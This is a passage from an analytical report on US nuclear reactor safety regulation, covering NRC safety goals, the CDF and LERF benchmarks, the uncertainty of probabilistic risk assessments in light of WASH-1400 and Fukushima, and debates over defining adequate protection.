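White calls this extremely conservative, because the release with that value of *p* accounts for only 8% of Surry's early-death risk. The most frequent of the seven kinds of release in his table has a *p* of 0.0044. Their average *p*, weighted by frequency, is about 0.011, which would allow a LERF of more than 4 × 10⁻⁵. White is right that the benchmark is tighter than Surry needs, and Surry's estimated early-death risk is only about a thirtieth of the objective. But the NRC wanted one number for every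 plant, and at another plant the worst kind of release might also be the most common. A strict count of early releases can also leave out some early deaths, because the largest contributor to Surry's risk, at 24%, is a release that White does not class as early.

Extending the result from one plant to all plants is less well supported than the arithmetic itself. In 1997 the ACRS said the staff needed to calculate a LERF for each site to check that the proposed figure was appropriate. One member, T. S. Kress, wanted a figure derived from the early-death objective that would be low enough for all existing sites.

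The cancer calculation starts from core damage, because a late release can cause cancers even if everyone has left in time to avoid early death. The objective limits the risk of cancer death to 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year meets it if core damage gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 0.02 chance of dying of cancer as a result.

| Benchmark, per reactor-year | Objective it stands in for | Highest chance of death that still meets the objective | Evidence on the actual chance |
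|---|---|---|---|
| LERF of 10⁻⁵ | Early death, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 per large early release | About 0.03 for the worst early release at Surry |
| CDF of 10⁻⁴ | Cancer death, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 per core damage accident | Below 0.002, if a CDF above 10⁻³ can meet the objective |

The last entry is an inference from the 1996 ACRS letter, which said that a CDF derived from the health objectives could exceed one in 1,000. The actual chance also depends on what officials do after the accident. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 1999), a follow-up to Callan's paper, reported that most of the dose that causes the cancer deaths comes from contaminated ground and food. State governments and the Environmental Protection Agency, not the NRC, guide decisions on keeping people off the land.

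If the committee's figure is right, the CDF benchmark is at least ten times stricter than the health objectives require, which makes it a new policy by the committee's own test. The ACRS still wanted to keep the benchmark and make it a fundamental safety goal, so that the tightening would at least be open. In 1997, NRC Chairman Shirley Jackson set out the arguments for and against this. In favor, the agency was already using the benchmark as a fundamental goal in practice, and a CDF derived from the health objectives might be unacceptably high. Against, several operating plants missed the benchmark by their own estimates, and it was hard to justify by the harm to society. The case for the benchmark is that core damage is worth preventing even when the containment holds and nobody dies, so it is better understood as a separate goal for prevention than as a surrogate for the cancer objective.

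For new designs, the reactor industry's Electric Power Research Institute proposed a stricter CDF of 1 in 100,000, which it called an investment protection goal. The Commission applauded the proposal in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement.

The staff use CDF and LERF, but the Commission never added either benchmark to its policy statement. In 2000 it agreed to include them and to delete the large-release guideline, but in 2001 it rejected the rewritten statement, preferring to wait for more progress on its other work with risk information. The 1986 text therefore still contains the large-release guideline, which the staff gave up trying to define.

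### Where the surrogates break down

The word "early" in LERF depends on how fast people can leave. The utilities' definition used fixed times, so analysts could apply it without knowing anything about the site. The NRC's definition refers to evacuation, which is more relevant to health but requires some knowledge of the site. A release ten hours into an accident might come after everyone has left, but if an earthquake has blocked the roads, most people might still be at home. In 1997 the ACRS said that the NRC did not yet understand the risk from such events well enough to be sure which health objective would be limiting.

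Like the health objectives, a yearly CDF can hide brief periods of high risk. The ACRS gave the example of a plant with a CDF of one in 100 per reactor-year for a single day. That day adds about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the chance of core damage, more than a quarter of the benchmark for a whole year.

Other difficulties come from the design of the reactor. The term "core damage" applies to solid fuel that is supposed to stay intact, but some molten-salt designs use liquid fuel. Some gas-cooled designs have a less airtight building in place of a conventional containment. The Commission recognized in 1990 that different types of reactor might need different lower-level objectives. Even where the terms apply, the numbers may not, because the Surry calculation is based on the radioactive contents of a large reactor. A large early release from a small reactor with a tenth of the contents would probably kill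 fewer people nearby, so a LERF of 10⁻⁵ would be a stricter limit for it. There was a dispute over what to use in place of these benchmarks in the NRC's rules for new reactor types.

Many sites have more than one reactor, but analysts have traditionally calculated risk for each reactor separately. If four reactors on one site each exactly meet the early-death objective, a neighbor's risk is four times what the objective allows. Small modular reactors make this problem more pressing. Twelve modules, each with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year, would together have a core damage accident about once every 830 years, although each accident would involve less radioactive material than one at a large plant.

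The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, a 2007 research report that did not represent a staff position, proposed adding up the risk from all future reactors on a site and comparing the total with the health objectives. It left out existing reactors, which would have made it easier to build on established sites, but people living nearby are exposed to risk from both old and new reactors. In 2003, the Commission had declined to approve a staff recommendation on combined risk and asked for more detail on the options. It later told the staff to consult the ACRS and the public.

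Adding the frequencies would still not be enough, because one earthquake or flood can damage several reactors at once, as happened at Fukushima in 2011. Early deaths occur only above a high dose, so two releases that would each leave a neighbor just below that dose could together kill the neighbor. A single-reactor study would then give too low a value of *p*, and an analyst would have to model the joint accident.

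The surrogates are weakest on harms other than death. If a containment fails two days into an accident, after a complete evacuation, the release does not count toward LERF, however much land it contaminates. CDF includes that accident but counts it the same as one in which the containment holds. The conditional containment failure probability distinguishes between the two if it covers late failures, which makes it the most useful of the three figures for protecting land. In 2000 the staff considered a separate goal for land contamination and recommended against it because the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. They suggested adding a sentence to the policy statement saying that there should be no adverse impact on the environment, but the Commission rejected the revised statement the following year.

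## How far can the risk estimates be trusted?

An official who compares a plant with a benchmark, such as a CDF of 1 in 10,000, needs the total from the PRA to be roughly right. Deciding which valve to fix first only requires the PRA to rank the plant's weaknesses correctly. A PRA can rank them well and still get the total wrong. The scientists who reviewed WASH-1400 for the NRC in 1978 came close to concluding this about that study.

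### The Lewis review

The WASH-1400 team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and the AEC's Stephen Hanauer had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC showed no such doubts when it published the result in 1975, stating in its press release that a plant neighbor's chance of a fatal injury from a reactor accident was one in five billion a year.

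Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that dealt with nuclear power, complained to the NRC about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In July 1977 the agency appointed a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included both past critics and defenders of the study.

In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees to be sound methods and urged the NRC to use them more. (A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes.) They credited the study they reviewed with mapping many accident sequences for the first time and with showing which kinds mattered most. But they could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of core melt was too high or too low. They were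 certain that its error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much.

Some of the errors they found made reactors look too dangerous. The analysts had given operators little credit for improvising, as the crew at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. Other errors made reactors look too safe. The study dealt poorly with failures that have a common cause, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study estimated. The data were sparse, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. One member, Frank von Hippel, went further, doubting in a footnote that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of core melt was well below the limit already set by experience.

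The reviewers defended the use of expert judgment where data ran out, and pointed to horse racing, where starting odds closely match the results over time. The comparison is weaker than they suggested, because handicappers see thousands of races a year and soon learn when they are wrong, whereas the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years, without a core melt.

The industry's reply disputed only part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* calculated that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could be too low by a factor of four at most, and that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So the reviewers and the industry agreed that the study had claimed too much precision.

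The NRC accepted the findings in its January 1979 policy statement. It withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary of WASH-1400 and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA where the data were adequate. A staff survey had found many mentions of the study in licensing work and three uses that needed another look. In one of them, the staff had used the study to confirm that plants with doubtful direct-current power supplies still gave adequate protection. Harold Denton, who wrote the survey, acknowledged that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainties.

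### What an interval can express

"Uncertainty" in a PRA covers three problems. The first is uncertainty about parameters, such as how often a pump fails to start. An analyst can use operating records to set ranges for these inputs, then calculate the resulting range for the CDF.

Siu and colleagues give an example in which the CDF has a 5% chance of being below 10⁻⁶ and a 5% chance of being above 10⁻⁴, with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The median is 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the analyst was overconfident and the range should run from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, the median stays the same, but the mean rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the NRC's benchmark. An error band that is too narrow therefore makes the mean too low.

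Models are uncertain too. Competent teams choose different models of how a crew will behave under stress, or how molten fuel will erode a concrete floor. An analyst can reflect this uncertainty in the interval by running several models and weighting each one, but the weights are matters of judgment. If the analyst uses only one model, the interval is calculated as if that model were correct.

The interval does not account for accidents missing from the model, because they contribute zero to the mean and to both ends of the range. Lewis and colleagues thought an analyst could never prove a set of trees complete, and could at best show that the omissions were probably small.

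Some risks that early studies omitted or treated only briefly have turned out to be large. WASH-1400 included only a cursory analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, and detailed fire models came several years later. Around 1990, French analysts found that the core damage frequency (CDF) during shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to the CDF at full power. Earlier studies had usually considered only full power.

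Even the first kind of uncertainty often goes unreported. Siu and colleagues collected recent CDF estimates for 61 US reactors, mostly from applications to change a license, and found that the companies typically gave no numerical uncertainty.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high reached the site. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave less than half that height. Seawater flooded generators, switchgear and batteries, and three reactor cores melted over the following days.

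Geologists had already found traces of a great tsunami that struck the same region in 869. Two such waves in about 1,140 years suggest a frequency of about one in 1,000 per year. If a wave of that size always leads to core damage, it adds about 10⁻³ per reactor-year to the CDF. The total is then almost the same whether the analysis of pumps and pipes gave 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.

The flood was also a common cause of failure, since it disabled backup generators together, along with equipment at neighboring reactors. An analyst who treated generator failures as independent, or assessed each reactor separately, would have underestimated the risk even if they had modeled the wave correctly.

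A defender of PRA can say that this was a failure to use the method. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the site, and the company had not acted on the result. An analyst who put that wave into an event tree would have seen that the generators were in the wrong place. This argument defends event trees well, but it does little to defend the estimates that companies published, which dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. Siu and colleagues, who think PRA is mature enough to support the NRC's decisions, concede that the treatment of some external hazards, including tsunamis, is less mature than the rest.

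Many of the estimates for other Japanese plants are higher now than before the accident, although the plants have more safety equipment. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare current CDFs for Japan's pressurized-water reactors with those the government published in 2004. They infer that the data and assumptions behind the older studies may not have been good enough to defend, and cite a remark by the risk analyst George Apostolakis about a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan.

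### Counting accidents

A simple check on PRA is to divide the number of core-damage accidents by the number of years that reactors have run. The result depends on which accidents are counted. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an environmental group, first listed 11 at reactors that had at some time supplied power to a grid, and later a narrower set of six: Fermi 1 in Michigan, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a more recent count that treats Fukushima as one accident. Siu and colleagues calculated the intervals in the last two rows of this table. The intervals in the first two rows follow the method they used for Cochran's six accidents.

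| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran's longer list | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Visualizing Energy, to the end of 2021 | 10 | 19,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran's shorter list | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| US light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

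The intervals assume that accidents are independent. The three at Fukushima plainly were not, so Cochran's intervals are too narrow. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a lower rate, one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

The 61 American estimates cover risks during operation at power, including those from earthquakes and other external events. They range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and average about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The rate from Cochran's shorter list is eight times that average. Estimates for new designs range from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, hundreds or thousands of times lower than the observed rate.

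With about 450 reactors in the world, Rose and Sweeting's rate implies a core melt roughly every eight years, compared with one every 44 years at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

Critics think the difference comes from what analysts leave out. In a critique of American risk studies, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that analysts assumed aging does no damage and reactor vessels cannot fail, even though embrittled steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. It said they also assumed that workers make far fewer mistakes than the record shows. The deep corrosion discovered in 2002 in the vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lends some support to the complaint about aging. According to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, the physicist M. V. Ramana objects to claims such as one core-damage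 accident in 1.6 million years for a French design.

Siu and colleagues reply that dividing accidents by years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl had a design that no American company could have licensed, and Fermi 1 was an early reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Even among American boiling-water reactors, estimated CDFs differ by a factor of 20. Plants also change, partly because of accidents, so a rate that includes 1979 reflects equipment and training that owners have since replaced. Pooling data across plants works much better for components, since pumps in different plants are similar. The NRC compared the failure rates in earlier PRAs with operating experience and found them generally consistent.

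If every American reactor had always had a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, there would have been about a one in six chance of at least one core-damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island is not strong evidence against the American estimates. The worldwide record is harder to explain by chance, because at the same CDF the probability of four or more accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one, is less than 1%. The world's reactors must on average have had a higher CDF than recent PRAs give for American ones. A defender of the recent PRAs can accept that, because those PRAs describe different plants at a different time.

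But that defense also removes most of the evidence that could confirm the estimates. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. If their true CDF were 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the average estimate, there would still have been about a one in ten chance of no accident in that time. Showing with 95% confidence that the CDF is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ would take some 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, about three times the world's total so far. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million.

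It is also unclear how much the industry has learned from its accidents. Rose and Sweeting looked for a decline in the accident rate as experience accumulated and found little or none, depending on the database. They had to rely on lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes none. With so few serious accidents, their test could easily miss a real improvement.

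### Near misses

Lewis's group recommended studying near misses, which are far more common than accidents. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, to estimate the risk from the whole reactor fleet over a given period.

Companies must report certain failures to the NRC. If something disrupts a plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, the program's analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If a safety system was out of order, they calculate how much that added to the probability of core damage while it was out. An added probability of one in a million or more makes the fault a precursor. The threshold for disruptions can be higher, depending on the plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford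 plant in Louisiana in March 2024 had a calculated chance of six in a million of leading to core damage, but it did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Most involved emergency diesel generators that had failed or were out of order. The ten years to 2024 had 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, with no significant trend in the overall rate. But the number involving diesel generators has increased, and the 16 in the last three years tie the record.

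Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of power from the grid, account for about 65% of the total risk. A count of precursors is a poor measure of risk because one more event of that size would outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Hunter takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the companies' risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. The absence of a trend is weak evidence for that, because so much of the risk comes from two events.

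The program tests part of a PRA against experience, because it uses disruptions and faults that really happened. But analysts still depend on a PRA model to estimate the probability of the remaining steps to core damage. If the model omits a hazard, or treats two backups as independent when they are not, the calculated probability has the same flaw. Japan's nuclear regulator could not have learned about the tsunami risk from a precursor analysis of Fukushima's diesel generators before 2011 unless someone had included tsunamis in the model.

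Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, regard PRA as well developed but defective, notably for estimating the overall level of risk. They think it works best alongside statistics from experience and recommend combining the two. One of them works at a Swiss nuclear plant, so doubt about the overall estimates is not confined to opponents of nuclear power.

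### Totals and rankings

The totals can also be tested without waiting for accidents, by comparing similar reactors. Narukawa and colleagues compared 11 of the Japanese reactors with 26 American pressurized-water reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. They counted only accidents that start inside the plant and excluded internal flooding where they could. The average CDF was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in Japan and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the United States.

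They found no physical difference large enough to explain this. The extra safety facilities that Japan required after Fukushima reduce CDF by about a factor of two. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for some pumps and generators, in some cases by a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues did not recalculate the CDFs with American data, so they cannot say how much each cause contributes, and better maintenance may explain some of the difference. Still, a plant's reported CDF seems to depend heavily on whose methods the analyst follows, and a factor of ten can determine whether the plant meets a benchmark.

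The rankings in the same study are easier to believe. Takahama 3 and 4 have the lowest CDFs in the Japanese group, about a quarter of those at several other plants. When the emergency cooling water runs low, these two reactors switch to a new supply automatically, so the switch does not depend on the operators remembering to make it. They also have three relief valves where most of the others have two. An engineer can check both reasons without relying on the exact CDF estimate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷.

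WASH-1400 had a similar success. It found that the largest contributor to core melt in the pressurized-water reactor it studied was a problem with check valves, and by 1978 the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with it. It also concluded that small leaks, routine disruptions and human error were important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the Commission's 1979 statement, a routine disruption at Three Mile Island led to a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

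Comparisons within one model are more reliable than totals because many of the errors cancel. If an analyst sets every pump's failure rate at half its true value, the CDF is too low, but the model may still rank the pumps correctly. The same applies to the change in CDF when an owner alters the plant. Siu and colleagues consider this change less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than the CDF itself.

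The errors cancel only if they are similar throughout the model. Analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions and refine only the sequences that look important. A pessimistic estimate for a fire may then be compared with a realistic one for a broken pipe, and the fire will rank too high. A hazard that is missing from the model has no rank, so even a perfectly accurate ranking of pumps and valves at Fukushima would not have led anyone to move the generators to higher ground.

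## Why are the safety goals not licensing criteria?

In its 1986 policy statement, the Commission said that the safety goals do not replace the NRC's regulations, so a company whose plant meets the goals must still obey every rule. It also did not intend the goals to be the sole basis for any licensing decision, though officials may consider risk information as one factor. This policy was less restrictive than the earlier two-year trial, when nobody could use the goals in licensing at all.

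The Commission said it treated the health objectives as "aiming points or numerical benchmarks" rather than licensing criteria because the estimation methods were uncertain and the data had gaps. Travers kept that wording in the revised statement he sent the Commission in 2001. Treating the objectives as benchmarks did not settle whether a plant that misses the goals still gives adequate protection.

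### The 1990 memorandum

The Commission addressed this question in June 1990, in its reply to a staff paper on implementing the goals. Its secretary, Chilk (1990), told the staff in *SECY-89-102* that adequate protection is "a case by case finding". Officials make this finding for one plant at one site, in light of the regulations as a whole. The goals are used more generally, to help the staff judge existing regulations and write new ones. The Commission saw no need to define adequate protection in general or to link it directly to the goals.

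One reason is that the Commission thought the total risk estimates from probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) were too uncertain to support numerical licensing standards. A sample of PRAs suggested that plants did better than the health objectives required, so the Commission does not seem to have been protecting plants that would have failed them.

The Commission also had a legal reason for not making the goals licensing criteria. The NRC has a rule on when it may impose a backfit, which is a new requirement for a plant it has already approved. In defending that rule in court, the NRC had argued that companies must provide adequate protection whatever it costs, and that costs count only for improvements beyond that level. The Commission did not want to blur this distinction. It treated the goals as guidance on how far beyond the required minimum the staff should go when they propose improvements,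 so the goals are closer to an upper limit on what the NRC will ask for.

If the goals became licensing criteria, the level of safety the NRC aims for would become the minimum it requires. Suppose the NRC made a core damage frequency (CDF) of at most 1 in 10,000 per year a condition of every license, and one owner would have to spend $500 million to bring a plant down from 1.2 in 10,000. Under the backfit rule, the staff would ask whether the improvement was substantial and worth the money. Under the license condition, the owner would have to spend the money or shut the plant, even though the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

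The ACRS wanted a closer connection between the goals and adequate protection. According to the NRC history, the committee wrote in February 1989 that the goals should play "an important, but indirect, role" in defining adequate protection. It considered the regulations adequate only if the plants licensed under them met the goals as a class. It thought the staff was treating the goals as an aspiration that plants might never reach.

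The committee did not want to judge individual plants by the goals either. In 1987 it had proposed that the NRC keep estimating the risk of particular plants, as a sample of how well the regulations were working. If the sampled plants fell short of the goals, the committee would conclude that the regulations were inadequate, while the Commission would treat the result as a reason to consider better ones. Any new requirement for existing plants would still have to pass the backfit rule. The Commission did ask for a plan to compare the regulations with the goals, but it expected a full review to be a massive task and suggested that the staff consider a limited trial.

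### Two plants

A plant that obeys every rule might still have a CDF of 3 in 10,000, three times the benchmark. On the Commission's view, the NRC presumes that this plant gives adequate protection, and the estimate alone does not overturn that presumption. The staff could ask why the CDF is so high and look for improvements that meet the backfit rule.

The plant may still meet the health objectives. If the benchmark is at least ten times stricter than the cancer objective requires, as the committee's 1996 letter implies, the plant's cancer risk is less than a third of what the objective allows. An official who refused a license because of the CDF would be enforcing a benchmark stricter than the goal it stands for.

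On the committee's view, one plant with a CDF of 3 in 10,000 is little evidence against the regulations. If the other 99 reactors have a CDF of 5 in 100,000, the average is only 5.25 in 100,000. But if 25 of the hundred are at 3 in 10,000, the average rises to 1.1 in 10,000, and the regulations fail the test even though every plant complies with them. "As a class" might mean the average or nearly every plant. The committee had earlier wanted "all but a few" existing plants to meet its core-melt figure, and 25 plants are more than a few.

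A CDF of one in a million does not excuse a plant's owner from following the rules, but the NRC will not necessarily shut down a plant that breaks one. When the commissioners voted in 1999 on the staff's follow-up to Callan's paper, Commissioner Nils Diaz wrote that the agency normally lets such a plant keep running unless the violation creates undue risk. The owner can fix the problem or ask for an exemption. As Chilk explained, the Commission grants exemptions if the plant achieves adequate protection by other means, and some rules, such as the one on losing all alternating-current power, go beyond adequate protection. The claim that a plant cannot be safe while out of compliance is therefore too strict.

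The estimate itself is also open to doubt, because it may assume that the plant complies. For example, the plant might break the rule requiring electrical equipment to survive the heat and steam of an accident. If the analyst gave that equipment its usual failure rate, the CDF of one in a million applies to a plant with better electrical equipment than this one. If the estimate doesn't depend on such an assumption, and many other plants break the same rule with equally good results, the rule may be unnecessary. Both the staff and the ACRS wanted to use the goals to find rules that needed changing.

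### When compliance is not enough

The presumption that a compliant plant gives adequate protection comes from a 1973 licensing appeal about the Maine Yankee plant. *Proposed Guidelines for Applying Risk-Informed Decisionmaking in License Amendment Reviews* (Travers, 1999) states that, under this doctrine, an applicant who shows compliance with the regulations on an issue has shown reasonable assurance on that issue. This is a little circular, since the regulations then define the protection they exist to provide. The presumption saves the owner from proving the safety of every component afresh, but it works badly when an owner does something the regulations' writers never considered.

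That happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri. In a steam generator, thin tubes carry hot reactor water past the clean water that becomes steam for the turbine. If a tube bursts in a severe accident, radioactive material can escape without passing through the containment. In April 1996 the owner, Union Electric, asked to repair flawed tubes by depositing a sleeve of very fine-grained nickel inside them. No company had asked the NRC to approve this method before.

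The sleeves met the plant's design and licensing basis, except that the company still had to show that its ultrasonic inspections could monitor them. Late in the review, the staff realized that the high temperatures of some severe accidents would make the nickel's grains grow, which would weaken the sleeves. In these accidents, the reactor side of the tube stays at high pressure while the other side is dry and has lost its pressure. The staff estimated that such accidents would happen a few times in a million years at Callaway. Tests and models suggested that in such an accident, tubes with certain flaws might fail before other parts of the cooling system did. The order matters because if a pipe inside the containment breaks first, the containment can still hold the release.

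Union Electric said that its request was not risk-informed and asked the staff to decide on the design basis alone. The staff approved the request in May 1999. They limited the approval to two operating cycles because of the inspection problem, but set no limit because of the accident risk. Travers (1999), in *Electrosleeve Amendment Issued to Union Electric Company for Callaway Plant, Unit 1*, told the Commission that the staff had been divided. Some wanted to restrict the length of the flaws that the company could repair this way. The others thought that the evidence was too undeveloped to justify a restriction and that the accidents were rare enough to accept. Both groups had the same information but interpreted its uncertainty differently.

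That October, Travers proposed a procedure for similar cases. The staff would screen all requests for license changes, including those without risk information, for "special circumstances" in which compliance with the regulations might not produce the intended level of safety, such as the use of a new material or method. Engineers would first judge the risk qualitatively. If they had reason to believe the change would substantially increase risk and compromise principles such as defense in depth, they would ask the company to address the risk.

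The company could decline to share its risk analysis. The staff would then withhold the amendment until they had assessed the risk well enough themselves, and they could reject the request for lack of information. If the request met the rules, the staff would also carry the burden of showing that protection was inadequate or that extra conditions were justified. Even so, a company that did not share its analysis might wait a long time for its amendment.

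Under Travers's approach, when a change exceeds the numerical guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the staff must ask whether protection is still adequate and answer using everything else they know about the change. He preferred to compare changes in risk, which he considered more reliable than totals. He expected few changes to require this review. In a sample of about 700 submittals, roughly 10% proposed changes that might show up in a plant's risk model, and he expected only a few of those to have a substantial effect.

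Travers reports in *Final Guidelines for Applying Risk-Informed Decisionmaking in License Amendment Reviews* that the Commission approved the procedure for interim use in January 2000 and the staff finished it that September. Callaway's request would probably have succeeded under the procedure too, since the staff considered the accidents rare enough. But the staff would have had an agreed way to raise the question early, and the company could not have expected them to ignore it.

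### The refused revision

By the end of the 1990s, several outside bodies, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wanted the NRC to define adequate protection more precisely. The NRC staff proposed to study whether they could write overarching safety principles to address this. The Commission refused in October 1999. Diaz wrote in his vote that a precise definition, particularly a quantitative one, was "beyond present capabilities". Vietti-Cook (1999), in *Staff Requirements*, told the staff to work from the bottom up, using operating experience and both kinds of analysis. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan pointed out that the institute itself had doubted in its report whether a clear definition was possible while most reactor regulations were deterministic.

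The ACRS made the most specific proposal. In April 2000, a majority of its members recommended a new policy statement with an upper limit as well as a goal for each measure of risk. A CDF above about 1 in 1,000, or a LERF above 1 in 10,000, would be unacceptable and call for immediate action. No action would be necessary below the goal. Between the goal and the limit, the NRC would weigh the costs and benefits of reducing the risk. Three members dissented.

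The committee had first suggested this structure in 1998. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, answered that the backfit rule already created three regions: improvements the NRC must require for adequate protection, those it may require if they are substantial and worth their cost, and those it cannot require. The rule does create these regions, but it has no number at the boundary of adequate protection, and the committee wanted to add one.

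Travers also described a public workshop in November 1999 at which nobody strongly supported changing the statement. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and doubted the PRAs. Industry representatives objected that promoting a benchmark such as the CDF to a fundamental goal would in effect create a much more conservative one.

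In June 2000 the commissioners put off any numerical definition until they had more experience with risk-informed regulation. Their votes in the NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) show that they approved most of a modest update and told the staff to add that the safety goals are goals and not limits. The staff sent back a revised statement in January 2001. The ACRS had no objection, according to Larkins's *Proposed Revision to the Commission's Safety Goal Policy Statement for Reactors* (2000). In March the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, complained to the chairman that the revised statement contained major additions.

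On April 16, 2001, the commissioners rejected Travers's revision by four votes to one. Chairman Richard Meserve thought it would distract from more important work. Diaz thought it added nothing to the intent of the goals and could cause instability. McGaffigan said the push for it had come mostly from inside the agency, and Jeffrey Merrifield said the benefits did not justify the staff's time. Greta Dicus, who voted for it, considered it modest and timely. In *Staff Requirements*, Vietti-Cook (2001) told the staff to consult the Commission about a more significant revision later.

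The revised statement did not contain a numerical definition of adequate protection, so this vote was not a rejection of one. The majority turned the revision down largely because it changed too little to be worth the trouble. The Commission had declined to define adequate protection numerically in 1999 and 2000, and both times it called the idea premature.

### Would a number make the NRC more accountable?

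The main objection to a standard without a number is that it makes the NRC's decisions hard to hold to account. If the NRC finds that a plant gives adequate protection, neither a neighbor nor a court can compare the finding with a published level of risk. Meserve acknowledged in 2000 that Congress, its auditors and the ACRS had all at some time said that a more precise definition of adequate protection would make regulation more transparent and objective. Numbers can also enter decisions even when the standard omits them. In 1990 the Commission noticed that its staff had sometimes applied a numerical test of their own, by giving the word "credible" in the siting rules a probabilistic meaning stricter than the large-release guideline.

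Meserve worried that people would treat a number as a limit and "tweak" their models to meet it. He was writing about a proposal to make the CDF benchmark a fundamental goal, but his point applies with more force to a legal limit, because a license would depend on the result. The parties at Oyster Creek argued about thousandths of an inch of steel, which an inspector could measure again, whereas parties disputing a legal limit on CDF would argue about the model. In the lognormal example given earlier, widening the error band alone raised the mean CDF from below 1 in 10,000 to above it. If 1 in 10,000 were the legal limit, the owner's experts would defend the narrow band, the opponents' experts would defend the wide one, and a licensing board would have to choose.

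This is a good argument against turning the benchmark into a limit, but a weaker one against the ACRS's proposed upper limit. Deterministic rules also rely on models, including the calculations for emergency cooling, and boards and courts have dealt with those. The highest of the 61 recent American CDF estimates is about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the committee's limit, so few owners would gain anything by adjusting a model to meet the limit. Even with the wide error band in the example, the plant stays below 1 in 1,000. The disputes would concern the few plants with extreme estimates, whose safety most needs to be argued in public.

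With a limit set that high, people may come to think that any plant below it is safe enough. A hundred reactors with a CDF of 1 in 1,000 would have a core damage accident every ten years on average. An estimate can also miss a hazard, as the published ones for Japan did before 2011, and it only partly captures the quality of construction and maintenance. The limit would therefore have to be used only to reject plants above it, and those below it would still have to satisfy all the regulations. With that restriction, the committee's proposal seems better than having no upper limit, though it would rarely decide a case.

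The regulations are public and mostly specific, so an outsider can check whether a plant's owner obeys them, and the accountability objection is overstated for a single plant. It is much harder to check whether the regulations, taken together, are strict enough, and the Commission's 1990 position is less convincing on that question. The committee's class test would let the NRC publish the estimates for all its plants and compare them with the goals, without giving anyone a number to litigate in a licensing hearing. The Commission had a reason to hesitate, since a failed test might oblige it to order improvements whatever they cost. But it could have agreed to publish the comparison and explain any shortfall without accepting that obligation.

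## How does a risk-informed decision work, step by step?

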